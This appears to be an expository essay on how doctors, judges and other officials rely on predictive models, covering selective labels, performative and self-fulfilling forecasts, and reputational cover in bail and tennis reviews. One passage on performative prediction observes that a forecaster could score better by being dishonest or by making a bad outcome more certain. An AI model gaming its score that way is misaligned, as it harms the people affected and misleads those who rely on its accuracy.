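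The same reasoning applies to the psychiatrist whose model gives her patient a 20% risk of self-harm. If her threshold for admission is 10%, she should send him home only if she has evidence at least 2.25 times as common among patients who stay safe as among those who harm themselves. His sister's plan to stay with him for a month might be strong enough evidence, if the model did not already use it, but an impression that he seems calmer today may not be. Useful overrides depend on facts that the model lacks and that predict the outcome strongly enough to change the decision. Vivid or familiar facts can feel just as convincing without meeting either condition.

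### Goals that the model does not measure

Professionals may object that accuracy is the wrong standard because they have goals that the model does not measure. This objection is strong in the emergency department, where doctors admitted many patients who did not need it. That is sensible if they consider a missed bleed much worse than a wasted bed. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been correct 79% of the time, more often than with any other cutoff, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed admission.

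The objection is weaker for the bail judges, because the law there lets them consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also weighted each offence by its cost to society, in case the judges were concentrating on the most serious offences, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Concern for racial fairness does not explain the results either. About a third of the judges had smaller racial disparities in their release decisions than the algorithm, but the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller disparities. The same comparison would be less fair to sentencing judges, who may legally pursue several aims at once.

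Judges may also care about how a decision affects them personally. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found evidence that a recommendation changes those consequences, perhaps by protecting the judge from blame.

Companies can often serve goals other than accuracy without changing the forecast. Feddersen describes managers who adjust forecasts to show that they have reviewed them, and departments that push forecasts up or down for their own purposes. A planner worried about empty shelves can order extra stock and leave the forecast alone. If she raises the forecast instead, colleagues who use it to plan staffing or cash flow will rely on a number she does not believe.

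## Why may experience fail to show whether a model is reliable?

A doctor who works with a model for years can learn when to follow it and when to override it only if the outcomes she sees give a fair picture of its performance. Her own decisions can distort that picture, because they determine which outcomes she sees and sometimes change the outcomes themselves.

### Verification bias

When doctors test only the patients who look ill, a model's accuracy among those patients can differ greatly from its accuracy among all patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that researchers in diagnostic medicine have long studied this problem as verification bias, and cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Machine-learning researchers formalised it in 2017 as the "selective labels" problem.

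Suppose a model gives 100 defendants with identical files a 20% risk of a new arrest. A judge releases 60 of them and the police arrest 6 again, a rate of 10%, so the model looks too pessimistic. But if 14 of the 40 she jailed would have been arrested had she released them, the total would be 20 out of 100 and the forecast would be exactly right. She may have jailed those 40 because they made threats in court, which the files do not record. From the data, she can conclude only that the rate would have been between 6% and 46% if she had released all 100.

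Statisticians can narrow this range by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a single estimate by assuming that release is as good as random among people with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The first assumption fails when a judge responds to something outside the file, which is also when her judgement might add something to the model's. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem in their bail study by comparing lenient and strict judges, but that method needs cases to be assigned almost at random, and few organisations assign them that way.

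### A supervisor who may never know

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a supervisor who decides on a long series of similar cases, such as whether to perform a biopsy. For each patient, she has her own opinion and a machine's recommendation, and she does whatever seems best for that patient. If she performs the biopsy, she learns whether the machine was right and updates her belief about whether it is better than she is. Otherwise, her belief stays the same.

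They prove that she can fail to learn whether the machine is better than she is, however many patients she sees. If it is better, she may hesitate forever, regularly overruling it but never ignoring it completely. If it is worse, she may become certain that it is better.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the supervisor judges 75% of patients correctly, a good machine 90% and a poor machine 60%, and that these rates are the same for patients with and without the disease. Each verified success then multiplies the odds that the machine is good by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each verified failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. An unverified case leaves them unchanged. If she starts at even odds, nine successes and one failure raise the probability that the machine is good to 91%, while six successes and four failures lower it to 4%. If the verified cases were chosen at random, she would not need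 many to tell the machines apart.

But she does not choose cases randomly. Suppose 10% of her patients have the disease, the machine is good, and she trusts it enough to follow it.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Machine recommends a biopsy | Machine recommends no biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the disease | 90 | 10 |
| 900 without it | 90 | 810 |

The machine is right about 900 patients, but she sees only the results of the 180 biopsies. Half of them find no disease, so the machine looks even worse than a poor one. She stops trusting it and goes back to her own judgement. She then biopsies the 300 patients she suspects of having the disease and finds that the machine was right about 270 of them, in most cases because it had advised against the biopsy. She trusts the machine again, and the cycle restarts. With these accuracies, the cycle never ends if fewer than about 28% of patients have the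 disease.

She can become wrongly certain about the machine when most patients need treatment. Suppose the machine is poor and 800 of 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic have a disease that only an operation can confirm. If she follows the machine, she operates on 480 of the 800 patients with the disease and 80 of the 200 without it. The machine is right in 86% of these operations, close to what she would expect from a good one, and she never learns about the 320 patients whose disease it missed. If she had started by relying on her own judgement, she would have found the machine right in only 60% of the cases she checked. Her final belief can therefore depend on whether she trusted the machine at first and on luck in the early cases.

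De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove that a supervisor who always follows her own judgement, but notes what the machine recommended, eventually learns whether the machine is better than she is. Someone who acts on the machine's recommendations can therefore find it harder to evaluate than someone who only records them. The proof assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. If both tend to overlook the same tumours, she will overestimate the machine's accuracy.

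The failures depend on two assumptions that often need not hold in a real hospital. One is that missed cases never come to light, but many patients with a missed cancer fall ill later and return. The other is that the supervisor learns nothing from unverified cases. In the rare-disease example, a good machine recommends 180 biopsies per 1,000 patients and a poor one recommends 420, so she could tell them apart by counting recommendations if she knew the base rate. She could also calculate that half of a good machine's recommended biopsies should find the disease, compared with 14% of a poor machine's, so the 50% success rate that destroyed her trust was strong evidence that the machine was good.

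### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts that people act on often change the outcome, whereas a biopsy reveals a disease without causing or preventing it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They point out that developers usually see the changed outcomes as an unexplained change in the data and retrain the model.

Suppose that 40% of a hospital's patients would return within a month if they got no help. The hospital sends nurses to visit them at home, and for every 10 points of forecast risk, it provides enough visits to lower the true rate by 5 points. The first model learned from patients who had no visits, so it forecasts 40%, and the resulting visits cut the rate to 20%. A retrained model forecasts 20%, the hospital sends fewer nurses, and the rate rises to 30%. Further retraining gives forecasts of 30%, 25%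 and 27.5%, and they settle at about 26.7%, where the forecast leads to just enough visits to make the true rate match it.

Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, meaning that the forecasts match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. Retraining does not always reach this point, and they work out when it will. Suppose the hospital instead visits only patients with a forecast above 30%, and visits cut their risk from 40% to 20%. A forecast of 40% then leads to visits, which lower the rate to 20%. Retraining lowers the forecast to 20%, so the visits stop and the rate returns to 40%, which means no single forecast for these patients would come true.

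A stable forecast may also score worse than an unstable one. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) contrasts stable forecasts with performatively optimal ones, which have the lowest error once their own effect on outcomes is counted. In the first hospital, the stable forecast of 26.7% has an expected Brier score of 0.196. A forecast of 32.5% is too high, but it would get a better score of 0.189 because the extra visits reduce the rate to about 24%, and rarer events are easier to predict. When a forecast affects the outcome, a dishonest forecast can therefore score better than an honest one. Exaggeration happens to help patients here, but a forecaster could also improve its score by making a bad outcome more certain.

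### Accurate models that harm patients

Good accuracy after a model comes into use can be a sign of harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would benefit, and their earlier deaths match the model's prediction.

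The following numbers are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: survive six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours: survive six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates cases, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The model has caused 20 early deaths, yet its AUC has improved because the patients it harmed were those it predicted would do badly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

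A useful model can also appear unreliable. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them an effective drug, their risk falls towards everyone else's. The model then does a worse job of separating patients who have heart attacks from those who don't, and a hospital that monitored only its accuracy might withdraw it. The meaning of a change in AUC, a measure of this separation, depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

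| Earlier policy | Policy with the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everybody | Treat patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Treat patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |

A calibration check would have exposed a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the forecast would also have been wrong if the new policy had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated before and after it comes into use has made no difference to patients. Either it did not change who got treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment had no effect.

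These results hold in a deliberately simple setting, with two kinds of patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Real forecasts usually depend on many facts, so gains for some patients could cancel out losses for others with the same forecast. The model would then stay calibrated even though its use had changed many patients' outcomes. The warning about relying on accuracy still applies, but the table is not a reliable guide to most hospitals.

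*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a plausible hypothetical example, in which a hospital denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to anyone with a forecast chance of survival below 10%. If this excludes most patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may get worse. The hospital would also fail to notice if ECMO improved enough to save them.

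A forecast can prevent learning even when it does no harm. Suppose a model gives a patient almost no chance of survival, so doctors withdraw life support and he dies. His death appears to confirm the forecast whether or not he would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such a forecast "operative" if it changes only how the outcome came about. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would reduce the problem but leave the model with less data, and the few patients whom doctors treated despite a very poor forecast are probably unusual.

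### A calibrated forecast that misleads

Gopalan and Hu proved that people can do no better, on average, than to take calibrated forecasts at face value. Their result applies to the builder because covering concrete does not affect the rain and she knows how bad each outcome would be for her. A doctor may also want to learn from a forecast whether a treatment works, but calibration does not guarantee that she will reach the right conclusion. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows that in such cases a perfectly calibrated forecast can lead to a worse decision than no forecast.

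Suppose a doctor knows that certain patients live 12 months on average without a drug. She correctly believes that the drug adds about 8 months, but she is open to changing her mind. She would prescribe it if it added at least 4. A model forecasts 14 months for her patient. The forecast is calibrated, because a quarter of past patients took the drug and average survival was therefore 12 + 8/4 = 14 months. But the doctor thinks that all of them took it, so she concludes that it adds only 2 months. She withholds it, and her patient loses 8 months of expected life. If she had known that only a quarter took the drug, she would have concluded from the same forecast that it adds 8 months.

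Nyberg and colleagues simulated this kind of reasoning with an artificial decision-maker that chose between two doses of chemotherapy and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. When the decision-maker was wrong only about how well the treatment worked, the forecast corrected its belief and improved outcomes. When it was wrong only about the doses that past patients had received, the forecast sometimes led to worse outcomes than having no forecast. Mistaken beliefs about other influences on survival had to be extreme before they changed the decision.

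The simulations covered a single decision in a simple linear model, and real doctors do not apply Bayes' rule so exactly. A doctor who was unsure about past practice might also guess that some patients had not taken the drug. But better reasoning would not have helped the doctor in the example, because her only mistake was about the data. She needed the model's developer to tell her how doctors had treated past patients. Recent reporting guidelines ask developers to do this.

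### What people learn when they get feedback

People can learn when to rely on a model if they see how well both they and the model perform. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which students classified images with help from an algorithm. One group looked for cancer in mammograms, and others judged which way a field of dots was moving. The researchers told participants that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, and gave them training and feedback on their own accuracy. The typical participant was right about 95% of the time on easy items and 52% on hard ones.

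On an equal mix of easy and hard items, someone with these accuracies would get 73.5% right alone and 70% by always following the algorithm. Following it only on the hard items would raise the score to 82.5%. Participants moved towards this strategy, ignoring the algorithm on easy items and relying on it on hard ones. More opportunities to learn about the algorithm also led them to rely on it more and to test its recommendations.

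Feedback does not always help. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1986) in which people used school grades to guess which students had won honours. A simple rule was right 70% of the time, and some participants were warned that people who tried to beat it usually did much worse. Most still departed from the rule and scored lower as a result, and they departed from it more when they got feedback. They could not recognise any cases where their own judgement would do better, so each failure of the rule may only have encouraged them to look for a better rule. Liang's participants could see which items were hard, which made their feedback more useful. The psychiatrist gets little feedback and cannot easily tell which patients are hard for the model.

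An accurate model might also make its users worse at judging for themselves. Trattner (2026) calls this the "accuracy paradox" in *Verification Learning Theory*. The theory concerns people who judge whether evidence supports a claim with the help of an AI assistant's verdict, and then receive a correct explanation. Trattner proposes that they learn mainly by checking the evidence themselves, and that they check less when the assistant seems more reliable. They could therefore learn less with an assistant that is always right than with one known to make mistakes. The difference should disappear if the task forces everyone to check the evidence.

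This is a theory with simulations, and nobody has yet tested it directly. Trattner cites related evidence, including a randomised experiment in which school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam without it. This effect largely disappeared when the chatbot gave hints instead of answers. If the theory also holds for forecasts, a long run of success could leave users less able to notice when a model starts to fail.

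### Acting on a random sample

The most direct way to fill in missing outcomes is to act on some randomly chosen cases, regardless of what the model recommends. In a press release distributed by idw, a German science news service, Gurkan says people should learn from machines "constantly, not just selectively".

In the rare-disease example, the good machine advised against a biopsy for 820 patients. If the supervisor performed biopsies on a random 5% of them, or 41 patients, she would find that the machine was right for about 40 or 41. Each of the 41 represents 20 of the 820, so she could estimate that the machine was right for roughly 810 of the 820. Adding the 90 correct recommendations among the biopsies she performed anyway gives 900 out of 1,000, which is the machine's true accuracy.

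This means about 40 healthy people have a biopsy they don't need. Even then, the sample gives her little information about how often the machine misses the disease. Only ten of the 820 patients are missed cases, and a 5% sample would include none of them about 60% of the time. To find five, she would have to biopsy about half of the patients the machine had cleared.

To check the model's forecasts against outcomes, a parole board would have to release some people it considers dangerous. It could limit the sample to borderline prisoners, since a wrong decision does little harm when the risk is close to the level at which the board refuses parole. Their outcomes would help to show whether that threshold is in the right place, but not whether the model is right about the prisoners it rates most dangerous.

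### Recording a judgement first

The supervisor can sample fewer patients if she writes down her own judgement before she sees the machine's. When the two agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements can show which is more accurate. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 300 of the 1,000 patients, and the machine is right about 225 of those. She could perform biopsies on a random 40 of the 300, and would expect the machine to be right about 30 of them and herself about 10. If the two were equally accurate, the machine would do that well only about once in a thousand times.

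If she otherwise follows the machine, she would have performed about 12 of those biopsies anyway. The other 28 are extra, and on average one of them would find a disease that the machine had missed. This comparison counts a missed disease and a needless biopsy as equally bad, so she should also look at the two kinds of error separately. It also shows only whether she or the machine is more accurate, because she still learns nothing about patients whom both would send home.

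Writing down a judgement first takes time in every case, but it can also make people less likely to rely on wrong AI answers, as Buçinca and colleagues found in a 2021 study cited by Trattner. It may not improve people's own judgement, however. In experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), people who decided first and then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right.

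### Randomising who sees the forecast

None of these records show whether using the model improves outcomes. A randomised trial can, because it compares cases in which the decision-maker saw the forecast with similar cases in which she did not. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw defendants' risk scores only in even-numbered cases.

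Raji and Liu argue that such a design can give a misleading answer, because what the judge sees in one case may affect how she handles the next. Suppose she makes a habit of using the scores only if she sees them in more than 60% of cases. In a trial that shows them in half, she will ignore them, and the researchers will find no effect even if showing them in every case would change her decisions. A trial can also overstate the effect. If she can respond to only a limited number of high-risk warnings, she may act on most of them during the trial and ignore many when the number doubles. Raji and Liu base these possibilities on psychological research and explore them in simulations, so their work does not show that the Dane County judge behaved this way.

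Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising decision-makers instead of cases, so that some doctors always have the model and others never do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use. This design needs many more patients, because patients who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes. For example, if the correlation between their outcomes is 0.05, the formula for dependent forecasts shows that 50 patients of one doctor provide about as much information as 14 independent patients. A trial with 20 such doctors and 1,000 patients in total would be about as informative as one with 290 independent patients.

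Comparing outcomes before and after doctors start using the model costs less than running a trial, but other policies may have changed at the same time. Even a good trial measures only the effect of one version of the model on one group of users. If the trial shows no benefit, the forecasts may have been poor, or the doctors may have ignored good ones.

### Asking for a forecast for each action

Many models forecast what will happen to a patient if he is treated as similar patients were in the past. But the psychiatrist needs two forecasts for her patient, one if he stays at home and one if he is admitted. These forecasts also remain valid when the hospital changes its admission policy, as long as the effects of admission stay the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend developing models that make such forecasts when the aim is to improve treatment decisions.

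They are much harder to build from past records, because doctors do not choose treatments at random. Suppose admission halves the risk of self-harm for every patient, but psychiatrists mostly admit those who seem severely ill.

| Patients | Admitted | Risk at home | Risk in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severely ill | 90 | 40% | 20% |
| 100 less ill | 10 | 10% | 5% |

In these records, 18.5% of admitted patients harm themselves, compared with 13% of those sent home. A model without data on severity would estimate that admission increases the risk of self-harm. If the records include severity, the model can find the true effect by comparing similar patients, but nobody can be sure that the records contain everything the psychiatrists noticed.

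A trial that admitted patients at random would remove this doubt, but it would be ethical only for patients whom psychiatrists are unsure whether to admit. Its results might therefore not apply to the most severely ill. Even if both forecasts are good, each patient's outcome can test only one of them.

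## How does the prospect of review change reliance on a model?

A psychiatrist who sends a patient home may later have to explain her decision to an inquiry, a court or the patient's family. If a model recommended sending him home, she can point to the recommendation. If it recommended admission, the inquiry will ask why she ignored it. The prospect of review therefore gives her a reason to follow the model whether or not its forecasts are accurate.

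### Adding blame to the cost-loss rule

If the psychiatrist thinks only of her patient, her threshold for admission is 5%, because in the earlier example self-harm (L) was twenty times as bad as an admission certain to prevent it (C). Suppose she also expects blame, which she counts as a further harm B, if she sends him home and he harms himself. Her threshold then falls from C/L to C/(L + B), so the more blame she expects, the lower the risk at which she admits him.

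The blame she expects depends on what the model recommended. The figures below are invented and use the cost of one admission as the unit, so blame of 20 is as bad for her as the episode.

| Situation | Blame if he harms himself at home | Her threshold | Patient with a 3% risk | Patient with a 4% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 5% | Home | Home |
| Review, no recommendation | 10 | 3.3% | Home | Admit |
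| Review, model recommended home | 2 | 4.5% | Home | Home |
| Review, model recommended admission | 20 | 2.5% | Admit | Admit |

Her estimates of the two patients' risks are the same in every row, but her decisions change. Following a recommendation reduces her blame from 10 to 2, a protection called reputational cover. This cover can improve her decisions. Without a recommendation, fear of blame makes her admit the second patient, whom she would otherwise send home, and a recommendation to send him home reverses that. But a recommendation to admit moves her threshold further from the 5% that would be best for her patients.

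The table leaves out blame for needless admissions because people rarely discover that an admission was needless. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders' and judges' mistakes are also discovered only when they were lenient. Review therefore tends to make people more cautious.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges already had forecasts when the state introduced recommendations, so Albright could study the two separately. A 12-question checklist scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on the risk of missing court or committing a new offence that led to an arrest. A court officer told the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), and the judge set bail within minutes. From 8 June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and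 did not change how officers calculated the scores.

A recommendation adds a view about how much risk is acceptable. The legislature recommended lenient bail, meaning no money bail, for scores below 14. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had set lenient bail in only 32% of cases before the law. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4.

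Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. After the law took effect, lenient bail became 15 percentage points more common in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk ones, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

Cases near the cut-off allow a closer comparison, because scores of 13 and 14 represent almost the same risk. Before the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The recommendation seems to account for the extra 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% on a base of 16% (Albright, 2024 version). The estimate of the earlier gap is imprecise because it uses less than three months of data.

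The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which was previously optional. Some of the change could therefore come from judges hearing forecasts they had not heard before. Albright estimated how often this happened using the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to 4.6–6.2 points, or 30–40%. McKay's article reports a 50% increase for defendants just below the cut-off, but in Albright's 2025 version 50% is the unadjusted increase for all low- and moderate-risk cases.

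A second check covered people accused of minor offences who had a score of zero. A judge could see at once that they were low risk, so the label should have given her almost no new information. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. New information about risk is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Is it reputational cover?

Albright's explanation is that the legislature took on some of the blame for lenient decisions that went wrong. Anecdotes from elsewhere are consistent with this. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

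But Albright did not measure blame, and other explanations fit the same results. Judges who rejected the recommendation had to give a reason. A few words such as "flight risk" were enough, but even a small effort can matter in a call that lasts minutes. Judges may also have changed their minds about how much risk was acceptable once elected legislators had stated a view, or felt they had a duty to respect the legislature's wishes. The law ran to about 150 pages and changed other things, including which offences led to an arrest, although Albright excluded the cases affected by that change.

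Two other studies that Albright cites show that recommendations affect decisions, but not why. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after they removed release recommendations from their software, but the software's forecasts changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that judges' sentences followed sentencing guidelines even when someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. The judges may have followed the mistaken recommendations because they trusted them, rather than to protect themselves.

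A better test would compare judges who had more to fear from a bad outcome with judges who had less. If the Kentucky results occurred because the recommendation protects judges from blame, it should have the largest effect on judges who are soon up for election and on cases that newspapers would report.

### Judges before an election

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

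The blame model predicts this pattern. Suppose public attention doubles every kind of blame. The psychiatrist's threshold would fall from 2.5% to 1.7% when the forecasting model recommends admission, but only from 4.5% to 4.2% when it recommends sending the patient home. Attention therefore has more effect when sending the patient home would mean rejecting a warning. The judges' return to normal after the election also suggests that they had not become convinced the algorithm was accurate. If they had, they would have had little reason to stop following it.

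The rate of misconduct before trial changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not improve how judges use the algorithm. A judge who is afraid of voters may detain people she had good reason to release along with those she would have released by mistake. This could explain why scrutiny didn't help, even though most of the bail judges in their earlier study were less accurate than the algorithm. To use the algorithm better, a judge would have to tell these two groups apart, and facing an election does not help her do that.

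### When a recommendation is worse than none

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who receives an algorithm's recommendation and chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. She has some information that the algorithm lacks. If she rejects its recommendation and turns out to be wrong, she suffers an extra loss that does not count towards society's losses.

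This extra loss could come from an audit or a lawsuit, but it could also come from the person's own regret. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this produces the same behaviour if the person compares her result with what the recommended action would have achieved. A Kentucky judge might therefore follow a recommendation even if nobody would ever review her decision. Albright's data cannot rule out this explanation either.

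They prove that the larger the extra loss, the more often people follow recommendations and the worse their decisions become on average. A recommendation can do more harm than good. Suppose the files of 100 patients suggest that each has a 6% risk, so a model with a 5% threshold recommends admitting them all. The psychiatrist has talked to them and knows that 80 have a 3% risk and 20 have an 18% risk.

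| | Admissions | Expected episodes | Total harm (admissions + 20 × episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation: she admits the 20 | 20 | 2.4 | 68 |
| Recommendation to admit: she admits everyone | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Without a recommendation, her threshold is 3.3% and she sends the 80 patients home, but with one, it falls to 2.5% and she admits them. The recommendation is correct for someone who knows only the files, since sending all 100 home would cause harm of 120. It does harm here because it keeps her from using what she learned from the patients.

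Recommendations can still help people who are afraid to reject them. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, a case turns out badly if two numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1. The person sees one number and the algorithm uses the other. If a needless precaution and a missed danger are equally bad, her error rates are as follows.

| What the algorithm can recommend | Errors if rejecting it has no extra cost | Errors if she never dares to reject "safe" |
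|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |
| "Safe" or "risky" | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| "Safe", "risky" or "don't know" | 8.3% | 11.1% |

In the second row, the algorithm recommends the safe action when its number is above one-half. In the third row, it recommends the safe action only when the number is above two-thirds, and returns "don't know" when the number is between one-third and two-thirds. Adding "don't know" would be useful even to someone who doesn't fear review, because it gives her more information about the algorithm's number. The benefit is greater for someone who fears review, because it leaves her free to use her own information when the number is in the middle range.

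The practical advice is to withhold recommendations when the algorithm is least certain which action is best, because the person's own information is then most likely to change the right decision. McLaughlin and Spiess also find that a designer should give recommendations less often if people are afraid to reject them, although they prove this only when the fear is mild and some technical conditions hold. The psychiatrist's model, for example, might recommend admission only above 15%. A patient with a forecast of 60% is unlikely to have a true risk below 5%, whatever the psychiatrist has noticed, so recommending admission does little harm.

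With a "don't know" option, a designer can always do at least as well as either the person or the algorithm alone. If the algorithm always says "don't know", the person decides as she would have alone. If it always recommends what it would do, she overrides it only when she is confident enough to risk the extra loss, so her overrides improve on its decisions on average. This second result assumes that she judges the evidence correctly. The radiologists who counted the same shadow twice misjudged it, so the guarantee may fail in a real hospital.

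Even a risk score alone can act as a recommendation, because a doctor may read a high score as advice to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding some scores near the threshold as well. A score just above the threshold is weak evidence about which action is better, but it exposes the doctor to extra blame. If blame jumps at the threshold, hiding a narrow range of scores there loses little information and removes some of the distortion.

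This remedy has drawbacks that the theory leaves out. The designer has to know each user's threshold. Hiding scores between 8% and 12% to help a clinic with a threshold of 10% would remove the scores that clinic needs most, and it would not help a clinic with a threshold of 5%. A reviewer could also demand the hidden score after a death, and withholding it would then no longer protect the doctor.

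### Tennis officials under machine review

A machine can also review people's decisions. In professional tennis, officials call each ball in or out, and since 2006 players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, then shows the stadium where the ball landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares officials' first calls in 109 men's matches before challenges began with those in 589 matches afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded the balls in both periods, so the researchers could identify mistakes that nobody challenged.

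| Balls | Change in the rate of mistaken first calls |
|---|---|
| Landed up to 20 mm out (mistaken "in" calls) | +8.6 points |
| Landed up to 20 mm in (mistaken "out" calls) | −4.1 points |
| All balls within 100 mm of the line | −1.1 points |

The overall fall of 1.1 points has a standard error of 0.8, so it could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that knowing a machine would catch their mistakes did not make officials careless. The change also varied by shot, and on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, mistakes rose by 7.3 points.

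The shift towards calling balls "in" makes sense because a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct after a successful challenge. The call has stopped a rally that should have continued, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision. When an official wrongly calls a ball in, Hawk-Eye usually settles who won the point.

Suppose an official finds being caught wrongly calling a ball out 1.5 times as unpleasant as being caught wrongly calling one in, and both mistakes are equally likely to be caught. If he wants to avoid unpleasantness, he should call a ball out only if he is more than 60% sure it is out (1.5/2.5). He will call a ball in even if he thinks it 55% likely to be out, though the prospect of review hasn't changed his eyesight or his beliefs about where balls land.

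Among balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls. That difference alone should have made officials call more balls out. If they were trying to avoid the unpleasantness of being overruled, a reversed "out" call must have felt more than about one and a half times as bad as a reversed "in" call.

Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, so the shift may have other causes. Among tournaments observed both with and without challenges, it was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. Officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many close balls out. But evidence from within matches suggests that they were responding to correction. After a challenge reversed an "out" call, officials called more later close balls in, and after a reversed "in" call they called fewer in. The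 first response seems to have been stronger.

Baseball umpires adjust their calls after being corrected, at least briefly. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines the system that Major League Baseball adopted in 2026, which lets players challenge an umpire's call on whether a pitch was a strike. Machines overturned 54% of 8,447 challenged calls. After an overturned call, umpires adjusted their decisions on pitches near the same edge of the strike zone, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. Umpires' calls also moved closer to the machine's strike zone over the season, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of review because the league changed the official definition of the zone at the same time.

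An organisation that adds machine review should therefore expect people to make different mistakes, and should consider which mistakes matter most to it. Almog and colleagues calculate that a tennis authority would overestimate the value of Hawk-Eye if it ignored the change in officials' behaviour and a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. Similarly, if a hospital used a model to check for missed diagnoses but never for needless admissions, missed diagnoses could fall while needless admissions rose.

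### Judging the outcome or the reasoning

Reviewers can hold people accountable for how a decision turned out or for how they reached it. Suppose the psychiatrist sees 100 patients who each have a 4% risk of harming themselves if sent home. With a threshold of 5%, she is right to send them all home, but about four will harm themselves. A reviewer who looks only at outcomes will blame her for those four decisions, although they were sound. A colleague who admits all 100 will escape blame, but he causes more harm by her measure, which counts one case of self-harm as equal to 20 admissions. His 100 admissions exceed the equivalent of 80 that result from her decisions.

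A reviewer who judges the reasoning would ask whether 4% was a sensible estimate and 5% a sensible threshold. The answers are the same for all 100 patients, so the doctor has no reason to admit people merely to protect herself. In practice, the two kinds of review are hard to separate. McLaughlin and Spiess note that official evaluators of American judges assess the reasoning in written opinions and are not supposed to consider outcomes. But the evaluators may know how a case turned out, and that can affect their judgment of the reasoning.

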